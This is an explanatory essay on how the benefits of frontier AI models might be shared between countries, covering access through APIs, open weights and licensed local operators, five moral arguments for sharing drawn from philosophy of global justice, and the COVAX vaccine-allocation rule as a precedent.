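# Sharing the benefits of AI models between countries, and the ethics of access only through an API

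## What is being shared, and how a country gets access to a model

Sharing the benefits of AI between countries is a problem in international ethics and policy because companies in the United States and China make nearly all of the most capable AI models. Other countries pay to use these models, download the ones released for free, or go without. Writers disagree on whether these countries have a claim to a share of the benefits and whether the shares should be equal. They also disagree on whether it is fair for a country to have access to a model only through a service that a foreign company or government can switch off.

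A health ministry in a country with no AI developer of its own might want the best model available to summarise patient records and answer nurses' questions in the local language. It can probably buy access from a company abroad, at that company's price and under its rules, but the very best model may be open only to a short list of customers. It can also download a somewhat weaker model for free, but it may not own a machine able to run it. Whether any of this is fair depends partly on how models work and on what a provider can take back.

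### Models, weights and computing power

An AI model is a computer program that takes in text, images or sound and produces an answer. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The core of a model is its weights, the numbers that its developer's computers adjusted during training to improve its answers. Llama 3.1 405B, from the American company Meta, has 405 billion weights. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of how states without AI developers depend on those that have them. When the ministry asks a question, specialised chips turn the words into numbers, run these through the weights and produce the reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Computing power, or "compute", means these chips and the software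 and data centres around them.

Anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can run it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. But the weights are a file, so a second copy costs little more than the download, and giving it to one country takes nothing from another. Computing power has to be divided, because a chip can serve only so many requests an hour, and the time it spends on requests from one country's hospitals is not available to anyone else's.

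A model that anyone may download can still be too expensive for most people to run. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish releasing a model from giving people real access to it, and they price the equipment needed to run one. The recommended equipment for DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model that anyone may download, is eight Nvidia H200 chips. At about $32,000 each, the chips cost about $256,000 before servers, electricity and staff. Those prices are from early 2025, and models have grown since. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about twenty H200s and leave no room for the computation itself.

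The same comparison lists DeepSeek v3's output at $1.10 per million tokens when bought as a service. For the price of the eight chips, the ministry could have bought some 230 billion tokens, enough for hundreds of millions of pages. Few health ministries need that much text, so one that buys the chips is paying mostly for control. The value of that control depends on how far the ministry can trust the service.

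The ministry may also be asking for a larger model than it needs. In distillation, a developer trains one model (the "student") on the answers of a stronger one (the "teacher"), so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities. Solaiman and colleagues mention small distilled versions of another DeepSeek model that run on a personal computer. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends cheap, task-specific "small AI" more generally, on the grounds that developing economies gain most by adapting it to local languages and needs. That seems right for summarising records, but it is less convincing where the ministry has an opponent. Woodward and Rogoyski, who write about cyber security, agree that much defensive work can run on older models, but they call a trailing capability "a floor, not parity", because attackers get newer ones. A hospital's note-taking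 software can be a year behind without much harm, but that may be too far behind for its network defences.

### The ladder of access

Bengio and colleagues list seven ways of sharing a model, from fully closed to fully open. Five ways matter for a country, including one that is not on their list.

| Rung | What the user can do | What the provider sees | Can the provider end access? |
|---|---|---|---|
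| No access | Nothing | Nothing | There is none to end |
| Access for selected organisations | Send requests, on conditions set for that group | Who the users are and what they ask | Yes, for one organisation or all |
| API access | Send requests from its own software; with some models, also adjust the model to its needs | The account, the requests and the answers | Yes, at once |
| Weights held by a licensed local operator | Run the model on machines in its own country, within the licence | Whatever the licence obliges the operator to report | In law, yes; in practice only if the operator complies or the software has a lock |
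| Open weights | Run, study, modify and pass on the model | Nothing after the download | No |

An application programming interface, or API, is a set of rules for how one program sends requests to another. With API access, the ministry's software sends each question to the provider's computers and receives an answer, and the weights never leave the provider. A chatbot on a phone works the same way, with a chat window in place of the ministry's software. The ministry needs no chips and can start the same day, but its patients' details pass through a foreign company's computers unless it removes them first. The ministry also has only revocable access, which the provider or the provider's government can end without the user's consent.

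According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the US Department of Commerce told the American developer Anthropic in June 2026 that it needed a licence before supplying its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched both models off for all its customers. Firms and public bodies in allied countries got no notice that they would lose the models, and their contracts gave them no remedy.

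Still, there are good arguments for the provider's position. A company that sees the requests can notice someone building malicious software and close the account. This is the reasoning behind "structured access", the proposal that developers use a service such as an API to control who uses a model and how. Even with an API, a customer who stores enough answers can train another model on them, which is called distillation, and the provider cannot take the answers back. Providers therefore have a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to monitor what customers ask.

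Access for selected organisations usually works by the same technical means, but is limited to those on an approved list. Two weeks after the June order, the Commerce Department exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for the more specialised of the two models. Whether the ministry gets access then depends on who writes the list and by what standard. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the government had published no criteria for its original order.

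Bengio and colleagues leave out one level of access, the licensed local operator. Here the developer gives the weights under contract to an organisation such as a national data centre, which runs the model for domestic users and may not pass it on. Woodward and Rogoyski say that a state with no AI industry can realistically have domestic infrastructure running licensed or open models, at a cost of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Patient records stay in the country, and no one abroad can suddenly cut off the service unless the developer has built in a way to do so. The developer can still refuse to supply the next version, and its government can forbid it to. Developers also have a serious reason to avoid this arrangement, because every extra copy of the weights must be guarded against theft, and a thief can remove the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting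 that AI data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

With open weights, the developer publishes the model file for anyone to download, run and modify. ("Open source" is a stricter term, which usually requires the training code and documentation as well.) No one can recall such a release. Websites that host the file can take it down, which stops casual users, but copies remain elsewhere. Solaiman and colleagues list privacy, a version that stays the same, and freedom to adapt the model as benefits of running it locally. The drawback they list is that no provider can monitor what anyone does with it. An open release can't give a government ministry a copy that no one can take back without giving a criminal gang the same.

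That security also applies only to one version of one model, and the developer may not publish the weights of the next version. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open ones. A ministry that relies on open weights depends on somebody continuing to publish them.

### What counts as a benefit, and whose share it is

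A country might want more than the use of models. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits, and sorts these efforts into three kinds. A country can receive resources for building AI (chips, data, trained people, and knowledge of how to train a model). It can receive the use of AI systems, through an application, an API or open weights. Or it can receive money, such as a portion of AI companies' profits or of the taxes on them.

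A country can have the use of a model, the resources to build one, or a share of the money without having the other two. A ministry with an API contract can use a model but doesn't gain the ability to build one, and it pays the producer. A country that received a yearly payment from a global AI fund might have no access to a frontier model. The resources for building are the hardest to share usefully because each needs the others. Dennis and colleagues warn that chips are of little use to a country without engineers who can work with them. Some of these resources, such as rented computing power in a foreign data centre, are also as easy to cut off as an API.

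Which kind of sharing a country should want depends on why sharing matters. Dennis and colleagues distinguish economic growth in poorer countries from technological self-determination, meaning a country's power to shape the AI it relies on. Cheap and steady API access may be enough for growth, though money might work even better, but no amount of API access provides self-determination. Many disputes about whether an offer of access is generous arise because one side is considering what users get and the other is considering who makes the decisions.

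"Equal shares" is ambiguous too. Suppose a fund has 1,010 chips for two countries, one with 100 million people and one with 1 million. If the countries get equal shares, each receives 505 chips, and the small country has a hundred times as much computing power per person. If people get equal shares, the large country receives 1,000 chips and the small one 10, which is too few to hold a model the size of Kimi K3. Dividing the chips equally per person could therefore leave the small country unable to run the model, which is a reason to pool the chips or guarantee every country a minimum. Governments faced a similar choice when they divided COVID-19 vaccines. The weights don't need to be divided, because both countries can have the whole file.

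The two kinds of equality also set different standards for when sharing is complete. A provider that serves the ministry on fair terms has done its part if the claim belongs to the state. But if the claim belongs to individual people, a contract that helps only two hospitals in the capital meets very little of it.

### Who has what in 2026

Woodward and Rogoyski use the term "producer states" for the states whose companies make frontier models, in practice the United States and China. All other states, rich or poor, are non-leading countries, including both France and Chad. The line between the two groups is not perfectly sharp. Dennis and colleagues noted in 2025 that companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were also pursuing frontier capabilities and might one day make their countries producer states.

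They have not done so yet. American and Chinese companies made virtually all of the top-ranked models, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, updated in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank. On a broader count of "notable" models, The Next Web (2026) reported 50 from American companies in 2025 and 30 from Chinese ones, twice as many Chinese models as in 2024.

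Computing power is about as concentrated. According to CNAS, 90 percent of the computing power needed for frontier AI is in the two producer states, though that figure is based on data from mid-2025. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) reports that the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters as of May 2025. It adds that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than a single site in Indiana. A country can therefore be wealthy and still depend on others.

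CNAS (2026) counted 16 governments backing "sovereign AI" projects in 2023, and 67 countries and the European Union by the middle of 2026, with Ghana, Nepal and Paraguay among the new additions. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects in the index disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have at least one American partner. A government that runs models in a national data centre full of American chips doesn't need an American API, but it still depends on further shipments of chips.

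AI use follows a different pattern. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the proportion of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product that quarter, based on the company's own usage data, corrected for device share and internet access. The United States ranked 21st, at 31.3 percent. The United Arab Emirates ranked first, at 70.1 percent, and Singapore second, at 63.4 percent, though neither is a producer state. So a country can use a lot of AI without making any of the leading models, as long as the makers keep supplying them.

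The gap between rich and poor countries is wide. In the first half of 2025, 22.9 percent of working-age people in the Global North used AI, against 13.1 percent in the Global South. For the second quarter of 2026 the figures were 28.8 and 16.2 percent, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's following release. Microsoft describes the gap as widening, and it did grow from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points, but the ratio between the two rates hardly changed, rising from about 1.75 to 1.78. The measure is also crude, because it counts someone who asked one question the same as someone who works with a model allday, and it does not distinguish a frontier model from a weak one. The average for the South also hides lower rates in many places. Bengio and colleagues think that use is probably below 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia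 and Latin America.

Much of the difference in use has little to do with who controls the models. Microsoft estimates that 65.7 percent of people in the Global South have internet access and 48.2 percent have basic digital skills, compared with 90.1 and 70.1 percent in the North. As a share of people with digital skills, AI users make up roughly 39 percent in the North and 32 percent in the South, a far smaller gap than the one in overall use. (The calculation is rough, because the two figures do not cover quite the same population.) Language also matters. Microsoft links the fast growth in South Korea and Japan partly to models that had become much better at Korean and Japanese. Even if the health ministry got the best model for free, with access no one could revoke, about a third of people in the Global South would still have no internet connection to use it.

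## Five moral arguments for sharing AI with everyone, and their limits

A gap in access between countries does not by itself show that anyone has done wrong. If the health ministry lacks access to a frontier model, someone still has to explain why a company on another continent, or that company's government, should do anything about it.

Conn (2018), in *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible*, presented the principle that AI "should benefit and empower as many people as possible". Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue for a stronger "Central Claim", that everyone is morally entitled to benefit materially from the invention and use of advanced technology. Both work at Google DeepMind, part of a company that would have to do some of the sharing, though they write in their own names.

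"Everyone" includes people who had no direct part in making the technology. "Materially" means people must actually be in a position to enjoy the benefit, so the mere opportunity is not enough. An API that accepts customers from every country does not meet this standard for people without an internet connection. "Advanced" technologies are those that transform many areas of life and could do enormous good. The claim does not include a right to help govern the technology, which Gabriel and Kasirzadeh treat separately.

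Gabriel and Kasirzadeh open with two inventions. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps, which could save mother and child in a difficult birth. The family hid the instrument for more than three generations to protect its business. In 1723 Jan Palfijn made public a similar device of his own, and within a decade it was part of standard medical practice. Volvo, by contrast, let other manufacturers use its engineer Nils Bohlin's three-point seat belt for free in 1959. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite estimates that the belt saved 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

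It is easier to justify sharing forceps and seat belts than sharing AI, because they do little damage in the wrong hands and a manufacturer who has the design can make them without a data centre. The moral case for sharing AI therefore needs more than a comparison with them, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh offer five arguments.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Everyone has a right to the basic goods of a decent life. Some technologies are necessary for supplying those goods, or are the best feasible way to do it. | People who lack the goods have a claim to benefit from the technologies. |
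| Beneficence | Anyone who can do something extraordinarily good at little cost ought to do it. Developers can do this by spreading the benefits of what they make. | Developers ought to spread the benefits. |
| Circumstances of birth | It is unfair that some people are worse off than others through no fault of their own. Country of birth has this effect, and technology can reduce it. | Those with good fortune ought to use technology to make life chances fairer. |
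| Tree of knowledge | Every invention draws on what humanity has learned and on work that people around the world do now. Those who profit from a joint effort owe the other participants a return. | Developers owe a return to everyone. |
| Global economic justice | Principles of justice apply to institutions that shape people's lives without their consent. The world economy is one, and it is unjust. | Those who gain from it, or who are able to help, ought to use technology to correct it. |

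Gabriel and Kasirzadeh do not think that any one of these settles the matter.

### A right to what a decent life requires

Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Gabriel and Kasirzadeh rely on a narrower idea, that people have a claim to the food, health care, shelter and schooling they need to live decently. Few readers will reject that, but it is harder to show that people also have a claim to AI. They concede that many ordinary uses of AI are not yet necessary for anyone's rights. A ministry could also improve its clinics without AI, for example by hiring nurses.

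Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that a technology may be the best feasible means even where it is not the only one. Foreign aid comes with conditions and institutional reform can take decades, whereas mobile phones spread quickly through low-income countries and helped with trade, schooling and public health. Phones are a fair precedent for a cheap chatbot in a local language, but a poor one for a frontier model whose users need fast connections and trained staff. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh add that the content of a right can grow, so if AI makes better medicine possible at low cost, a decent minimum of health care will include more than it does now.

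This argument supports only a minimum for all. Once people have adequate clinics and schools, they have no further claim under it, so it offers almost nothing to a country such as France. The duty falls first on the patient's own state. If that state cannot or will not act, the duty passes to whoever can, which may be a richer state or an AI company. But this is what Kant called an imperfect duty, meaning that whoever bears it can choose how to meet it, so the ministry cannot demand a particular model from a particular company.

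A patient also has no right to model weights. An affordable API that gives the nurses what they need satisfies the patient's right to basic goods for as long as it works. But people have a right to enjoy those goods reliably, and a clinic that has reorganised its work around a service will struggle if the service disappears overnight. This is a reason to require notice before a service ends, or a fallback such as a weaker model on a local machine.

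The capabilities approach, which the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed, is a better way to tell whether people have reached the minimum. It measures what people are able to do and be, because two people with the same resources can lead very different lives. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including life, bodily health, practical reason and control over one's environment, and holds that justice requires a threshold level of each. Sahebi and Formosa (2025) apply her list to AI in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice*. One of their examples is that in early tests ChatGPT produced better translations and fewer invented facts in French and Chinese than in languages with little written material online, such as Javanese. Models have improved since, but two ministries with identical API contracts still don't receive the same benefit if the model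 works well in only one of their languages.

### Doing great good at small cost

Beneficence, the duty to do good, has no upper limit, so it also covers benefits beyond a minimum, which are most of those AI could provide. Its strictest form, act consequentialism, requires everyone to always do whatever produces the best overall result. Many philosophers reject this as too demanding, so Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use a milder principle, that we ought to do something extraordinarily good when it requires little sacrifice from us.

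The mild principle requires help only when it demands little of the helper, and the obvious objection is that frontier models are very expensive. The paper replies that "little" should mean little relative to the good achieved. But almost any sacrifice is small relative to a large enough gain, so this reply seems to remove the mild principle's advantage over the demanding theory. The paper accepts that some philosophers count the absolute sacrifice instead, and it leaves that dispute open.

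It is better to separate the cost of building a model from the cost of sharing it afterwards. The developer has already spent the hundreds of millions, and copying the weights or answering a nurse's question adds little. The remaining cost is lost sales, which is small where the customer could not have paid and large where it could. So the mild principle strongly supports very cheap access for poor clinics, but only weakly supports giving a model away to banks in rich countries. Any help that releasing the weights would give criminals or a hostile state must also be counted, so beneficence is the argument most open to the case for keeping powerful models closed.

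Beneficence does not require equality either. It usually favours the worst off, since an hour of chip time tends to do more good in a clinic with one doctor than in a hospital with fifty. But if a well-funded laboratory in Boston could use the same hour to find a treatment for malaria, the laboratory should have it.

### The lottery of birth

A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before age five than one born in a high-income country, according to UNICEF figures that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite. Nobody chooses where to be born, and luck egalitarians hold that it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own. This view leads more directly to equality than the arguments from rights or beneficence do.

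The British philosopher Simon Caney states the view in its purest form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013, revised June 2026) quotes his example of two societies, one rich and one extremely poor, that know of each other but have never had any contact. A person in the rich society receives far more than someone in the poor society with the same abilities and needs, and Caney can see no reason why that person is entitled to more.

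Michael Blake, a philosopher who thinks that equality matters mainly within a state, answers with his own example. Suppose the world has become perfectly just, and then Atlantis rises from the sea. Each Atlantean owns a few diamonds and so is much richer than the average person. Caney's principle implies that the Atlanteans have to share them, yet it is odd to say that a just world became unjust because richer people appeared. Caney continues the disagreement in *Coercion, Justification and Inequality*, where he defends equality as a global standard.

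The two examples differ in poverty as well as contact. In Caney's, one side is desperately poor, while in Blake's nobody is, so intuitions about Caney's case may be about poverty rather than inequality. This makes little practical difference for now, since both views recommend helping the poorest first. They disagree about people who already live decently but have less than others.

Even if Caney's side is right, people's chances in life are what should be equal, and AI is only one means to that. Giving every country the same amount of AI would leave most of the difference in child mortality. Equal life chances might require far more AI for a poor country, or less AI and more vaccines. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh themselves ask why the claim should be to a share of technology rather than money. They answer that access to earlier technologies such as electricity strongly shaped which countries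 prospered, and that rich states are not transferring enough money anyway. On the second answer, AI is a substitute for aid that should have come in another form, so the claim to AI on this basis would shrink if that aid came.

Some versions of the view place the duty only on states, while others place it on individuals and companies too. No version gives a reason to prefer sharing model weights over providing affordable use. Nor does any version give much support to the claims of rich countries that don't lead in AI, since a child born in Paris, for example, has good prospects whoever makes the models.

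### What developers owe to those who contributed

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's "tree of knowledge" is the stock of ideas, methods and data that people have built up over millennia, together with the schools, laboratories and public works that keep it growing. Language models, for example, depend on Leibniz's and Boole's work on logic. Science also has a norm that those who use shared knowledge should contribute something in return. They usually do this by publishing research, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that publication may be unwise where a technology has dangerous uses, and that a developer can then contribute through tools or services instead. A restricted API could count as such a contribution.

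Robert Nozick, the libertarian philosopher, objected to debts of this kind. He argued that if your neighbours set up a public entertainment system and you happen to enjoy it, they cannot make you pay for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI developers, unlike someone who happens to overhear the entertainment, collect humanity's writing on an industrial scale and build commercial products from it. This is a strong reply, but it raises the awkward question of who should be repaid. More than half of online content is in English, by a count that Sahebi and Formosa cite, and rich countries have produced a great deal of it. If developers repaid contributors in proportion to the text they supplied, much of the money would go to people who are already well off.

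The contribution of poorer countries is easier to see in labour and minerals. Companies pay workers to label the data that models learn from and to check the models' answers. Some workers have done tasks by hand that customers believed an AI was doing. In 2023, *Time* found that workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could make ChatGPT safer. Data workers in Venezuela also had low pay and few protections. The chipmaker Nvidia reported in 2024 that 37 of the 237 smelters and refiners in its supply chain obtained minerals from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or a neighbouring country. It also listed smelters on the Indonesian islands of Bangka and Belitung, where tin mining has damaged farms, forests and coral reefs.

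Sahebi and Formosa conclude that the AI industry puts "downward pressure" on the capabilities of people who may already be near the threshold for a dignified life. Mining harms workers' health and bodily integrity, and repetitive, closely monitored labelling work harms their self-respect, while most of the gains go elsewhere. Sahebi and Formosa argue that multinational companies have a duty to promote capabilities where they operate, and that rich states have a duty to give a substantial part of their income to poorer ones.

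The jobs could benefit these workers, some of whom might otherwise have no income. Sahebi and Formosa reply that companies in rich countries gain more than the workers do, that AI may later replace the jobs, and that the work teaches few useful skills. Inequality can therefore grow even when a worker gains, but this doesn't mean the worker would be better off without the job. It is also hard to link the evidence on minerals specifically to AI, because the same metals go into phones and televisions, as Sahebi and Formosa acknowledge.

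A more basic difficulty is that cheap access to a frontier model doesn't give the people harmed what they are owed. A villager whose water a mine has polluted has a claim to clean water and compensation, and a labeller with trauma has a claim to treatment and better pay. Sahebi and Formosa's own proposals reflect this. They want global standards for wages and safety, checks on an AI system's effects on capabilities before anyone deploys it, and investment in neglected languages and digital infrastructure. Only the investment is benefit sharing in the usual sense.

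Not everyone mines cobalt or labels data, so contribution alone is a weak basis for giving every person on Earth a claim to AI's benefits. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that nobody can work out each person's part in a worldwide effort, so the practical course is to share the benefits with everyone. That is reasonable for contributions as diffuse as a teacher's. But Nvidia's report shows that investigators can trace some contributions to particular places, and the people there should have priority over the general public.

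Philosophers who think humanity owns the Earth in common can give another argument that everyone has a claim. If the cobalt belonged to everyone, everyone could ask for a return on it. Leif Wenar holds instead that a country's resources belong to its own people, so the payment would go to the Congolese. Defenders of either view must also separate the value of the metal from the value that engineers add, which is a very large part of an AI chip's value.

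Every version of the contribution argument supports giving people a return that depends on what they put in. Everyone would get something, but some people, including the developers, would get much more.

### Whether countries owe one another equality

Claims based on the world economy do not depend on who helped to build AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point out that people cooperate in this economy on a vast scale, that international bodies and sanctions enforce its rules, and that it shapes people's lives whether or not they agreed to it. Many philosophers believe that such facts within a country give its citizens a claim to a fair division of what they produce together. It is harder to say whether people in different countries have the same claim on one another.

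John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which set the terms of the debate, defended the "difference principle" for a single society, under which inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off group. His later book *The Law of Peoples* (1999) included no similar principle among its eight principles for relations between societies. The last of the eight is a duty to assist peoples whose circumstances prevent them from having a just or decent government. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this duty aims to help a society sustain decent institutions and ends once it can, however large the remaining difference in wealth.

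On Rawls's view, a state that produces AI would have a duty to help a country whose courts, schools and clinics are failing, if AI would help to repair them. Technical knowledge might help more than money. The state would owe nothing to France, whose institutions already work, and its duty to the poorer country would end when that country's institutions could function without help.

Rawls had serious reasons for this. He believed that a country's prosperity depends mostly on its political culture and institutions, and that others should respect its decisions. Suppose two countries start equally rich. One industrialises, while the other prefers a rural life and works less. After some decades the first is far richer, and it seems wrong to make it compensate the second for a choice the second made freely. A similar argument could apply to a rich country that might have invested in AI twenty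 years ago but spent the money on something else, though it is less convincing for a country that never had the money.

The philosophers Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge used Rawls's own method to argue against him. Rawls had asked what rules people would choose if they did not know their class, talents or sex. Beitz argued that because economic cooperation is global, these people should not know their nationality either, and would therefore choose a difference principle for the whole world. Pogge called nationality an accident of birth, like race or gender, and saw no reason within Rawls's theory to treat it differently.

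Pogge later argued that rich states harm the poor, as well as failing to help them, by upholding rules that let whoever seizes power in a country sell its resources and borrow in its name. If he is right, their duty to the poor is much stricter, since nearly everyone agrees that we must stop harming people. Critics ask what baseline he is using when he says the poor are worse off. Mathias Risse observes that most people throughout history were very poor, so contact with rich countries may have raised incomes. Joshua Cohen adds that geography and domestic politics also cause poverty. Even if Pogge is right, the wrong lies in the rules on resources and debt, so sharing AI would be only one possible way to compensate the poor.

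Other philosophers defend Rawls's limit by explaining what is special about a state. On the coercion account, which Blake and Thomas Nagel hold in different forms, a state forces its citizens to obey laws that settle who owns what, and it can justify this to each of them only if it treats them as equals. It doesn't force foreigners in this way, so it doesn't owe them equality. On the cooperation account, fellow citizens together maintain the police, courts and property rights that allow each of them to plan a life, and equality is the fair return for that. Trade alone doesn't count as this kind of cooperation. Brian Barry noted that prehistoric peoples traded pottery and weapons, and nobody thinks this made them partners in one cooperative scheme.

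Christian Barry and Laura Valentini, in *Egalitarian challenges to global egalitarianism* (2009), reply to these accounts one by one. If cooperation means a system designed for everyone's advantage, with rules that all accept as binding, then a small elite that imposed its own rules on everybody else would owe them no equality, which is the wrong result. If it only means living under stable common rules, the world already has such rules for trade, money, borders and natural resources. If it means helping to sustain the institutions that others rely on, foreigners do so too, for example by complying with border controls that protect the wealth of rich countries.

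Barry and Valentini ask why coercion needs a special justification. The usual answer is that it limits people's control over their own lives. International rules also do that, and a poor country rarely has a realistic option to leave the trading system. For the person affected, it hardly matters whether one government enforces a rule or many do. They also reject the objection that a global principle can't apply without a world government to carry it out. Few Americans in 1800 would have acted on racial equality, but the principle still applied to them. As for national responsibility, no country determines its fate alone, and children did not choose their parents' policies.

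AI is a difficult case for the coercion account. When the US Department of Commerce imposed its licence requirement in June 2026, users abroad lost two models by the decision of a government they could not vote for. A defender of the requirement could say that withholding a product does not force anyone to do anything. That is plausible for a country that never had the model, but less so for one that had come to depend on it.

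Barry and Valentini claim to have shown only that these restrictions fail, not that justice requires global equality. Defeating seven objections to a view does not establish it. Valentini's own position, from work she defends in *Two Pictures of the Global-justice Debate* (2014), is that global justice demands more than assistance to failing states but less than full equality. That seems about right for AI, because shared rules and dependence create some claims between countries, but the ties are looser than those between people who share taxes, courts and elections.

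Those closer ties also give a government special duties to its own citizens. The strongest version of this argument holds that citizens of a producer state have paid for the universities and power grids behind its AI companies, and that their government, as their trustee, may not give away what belongs to them. More careful defenders of this view, such as David Miller, accept that foreigners have claims too, but consider them weaker.

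How much weaker our duties to foreigners are than our duties to fellow citizens matters most when helping foreigners hurts poor people at home. Barry and Wiens, in *What Second-Best Scenarios Reveal about Ideals of Global Justice*, imagine a rich country that opens its economy to a poor one. Incomes in the poor country rise sharply and the rich country's elite gains too, but its poorest residents lose, and the elite blocks any compensation. Someone who cares only about equality among all people must accept the change, while someone who gives extra importance to equality at home can refuse it. With AI, this conflict arises much more over chips than over model weights, because countries have to divide chips but can copy weights. A government may fairly put its own clinics first when chips are short. But its special duties to citizens do not justify withholding a copy of the weights unless the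 release would endanger them or deprive them of something else of value.

### What developers may keep

A libertarian would say that all of this leaves out the people who made the models. The developer raised money from willing investors and hired willing staff. Nobody had the model before it was built, so people who go without it are no worse off than they were. On this view, a right to share in the model is a right to other people's work. Bas van der Vossen and Jason Brennan argue on economic grounds that redistribution tends to do more harm than good, and that economic freedom is more likely to end poverty. And if companies could not profit from a frontier model, fewer would pay for the next one.

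The Chamberlens are a hard test for the first version. They took nothing from the mothers who died while the forceps stayed hidden, yet most people will still think they acted wrongly. A libertarian can agree, but add that nobody had the right to force them to reveal the secret. Nozick's case against paying for unrequested benefits was about what others may enforce, and a company can have a moral duty that no state should enforce. Property rights are therefore a better argument against seizing weights than against any duty to share.

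Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept much of the developers' case. Article 27 also protects the "moral and material interests" of authors, and effort and investment can justify a larger share. They reject only an exclusive right to benefit, because they doubt that anyone can acquire a right to exclude the whole world by a one-sided act such as inventing something, especially when other people contributed.

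Stated this way, the conclusion is mild, because hardly any AI company claims such a right. Companies sell to nearly anyone who can pay. The Central Claim requires more of them only because it includes the word "materially". If a developer sells worldwide at a price few can afford, many people receive nothing even though the developer has excluded nobody.

### What the arguments establish together

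The five arguments all conclude that people in poor countries have some claim to benefit from AI. Because the arguments rest on different premises, anyone who denies this conclusion has to reject all five. Even Rawls accepts part of that conclusion, as his duty of assistance shows. The duty applies to both companies and states. A company can lower its prices and improve its models in neglected languages, but it cannot be expected to bring electricity and internet connections to every village, which is work for the country's own government and for richer states.

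None of the five arguments requires open weights. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say that their claim is largely neutral between mechanisms, and they mention open release, free or subsidised access, ordinary markets and the redistribution of profits. Affordable access would be enough if people could really use it. Domination is the strongest consideration against relying on an API, but they give it only a line. In the republican tradition of political philosophy, a slave whose master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. A ministry with revocable access is in a much milder version of that position, even if the provider always behaves well. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* warns that benefit sharing can itself strengthen the concentration of power. However, republicans accept differences in power that laws and fair procedures properly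 constrain. A contract with notice periods and an independent appeal might therefore answer part of the worry without any transfer of weights, if it also bound the provider's government.

The five arguments support a guaranteed minimum for everyone much more strongly than equal shares. The arguments from human rights and capabilities require only that everyone reach a threshold, beneficence favors whatever does the most good, and the argument from contribution calls for unequal returns. Only the argument from birth and the more demanding theories of global economic justice treat inequality as wrong in itself. Someone who opposes equal shares therefore needs to reject only these two, which are the most disputed of the five. Both concern people's prospects as a whole, so neither implies that countries should receive equal amounts of AI or determines how to divide a limited number of chips.

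An argument for a guaranteed minimum may still support something closer to equality. Rawls himself objected to inequalities that prevent peoples from dealing with one another as equals. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, examine how unequal access to AI agents, systems that plan and act on their own, could produce unequal power and opportunity. In a trade negotiation, a side whose agents are excellent by last year's standards may still lose if the other side's agents are far better. Network defence is also competitive, but summarising patient records is not. In competitive uses, a guaranteed minimum would have to rise with the best model in use, because what counts as adequate depends on what others have.

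## How COVID-19 vaccines were divided, and what equal shares between countries mean

Guaranteeing everyone a minimum does not settle how to divide something scarce. Governments faced that problem in 2020, when they expected COVID-19 vaccines but knew that factories could not make enough for everyone at first. According to Gavi (2023), an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, 190 economies had joined the COVAX programme by the end of that year. COVAX pooled money to buy doses and divided them between its members, at first by a rule of equal shares.

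### A fifth of every country

The World Health Organization (WHO, 2020) set out the rule for dividing vaccines between countries in a plan dated 9 September 2020. Each country would first receive doses for 3 percent of its people, which in most countries would cover front-line staff in health and social care. Further batches would follow until every country had enough for 20 percent, which WHO expected to cover most people over 65 and most of those with dangerous medical conditions. WHO would consider each country's circumstances only after that. If doses were still very short, countries at higher risk would get theirs faster. WHO proposed to judge risk by the spread of the virus, the spread of influenza, the strength of the health system and the number of full hospital beds.

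A country of 50 million would therefore get ten times as many doses as a country of 5 million. The rule gave equal shares per head, and it treated countries alike in that all would receive doses for the same percentage of their people at about the same time, regardless of how rich they were or how badly the virus had hit them.

WHO chose a fixed percentage for mostly practical reasons. Nobody knew when a vaccine would arrive or where the pandemic would be worst by then. Under a fixed percentage, governments knew in advance roughly what they would get, and manufacturers knew where their products would go. WHO also hoped this certainty would persuade governments to join. It seems to have helped, since experts interviewed for *Expert Views on COVAX and Equitable Global Access to COVID-19 Vaccines* thought the flat 20 percent had attracted a variety of countries, including some that paid for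 their own doses.

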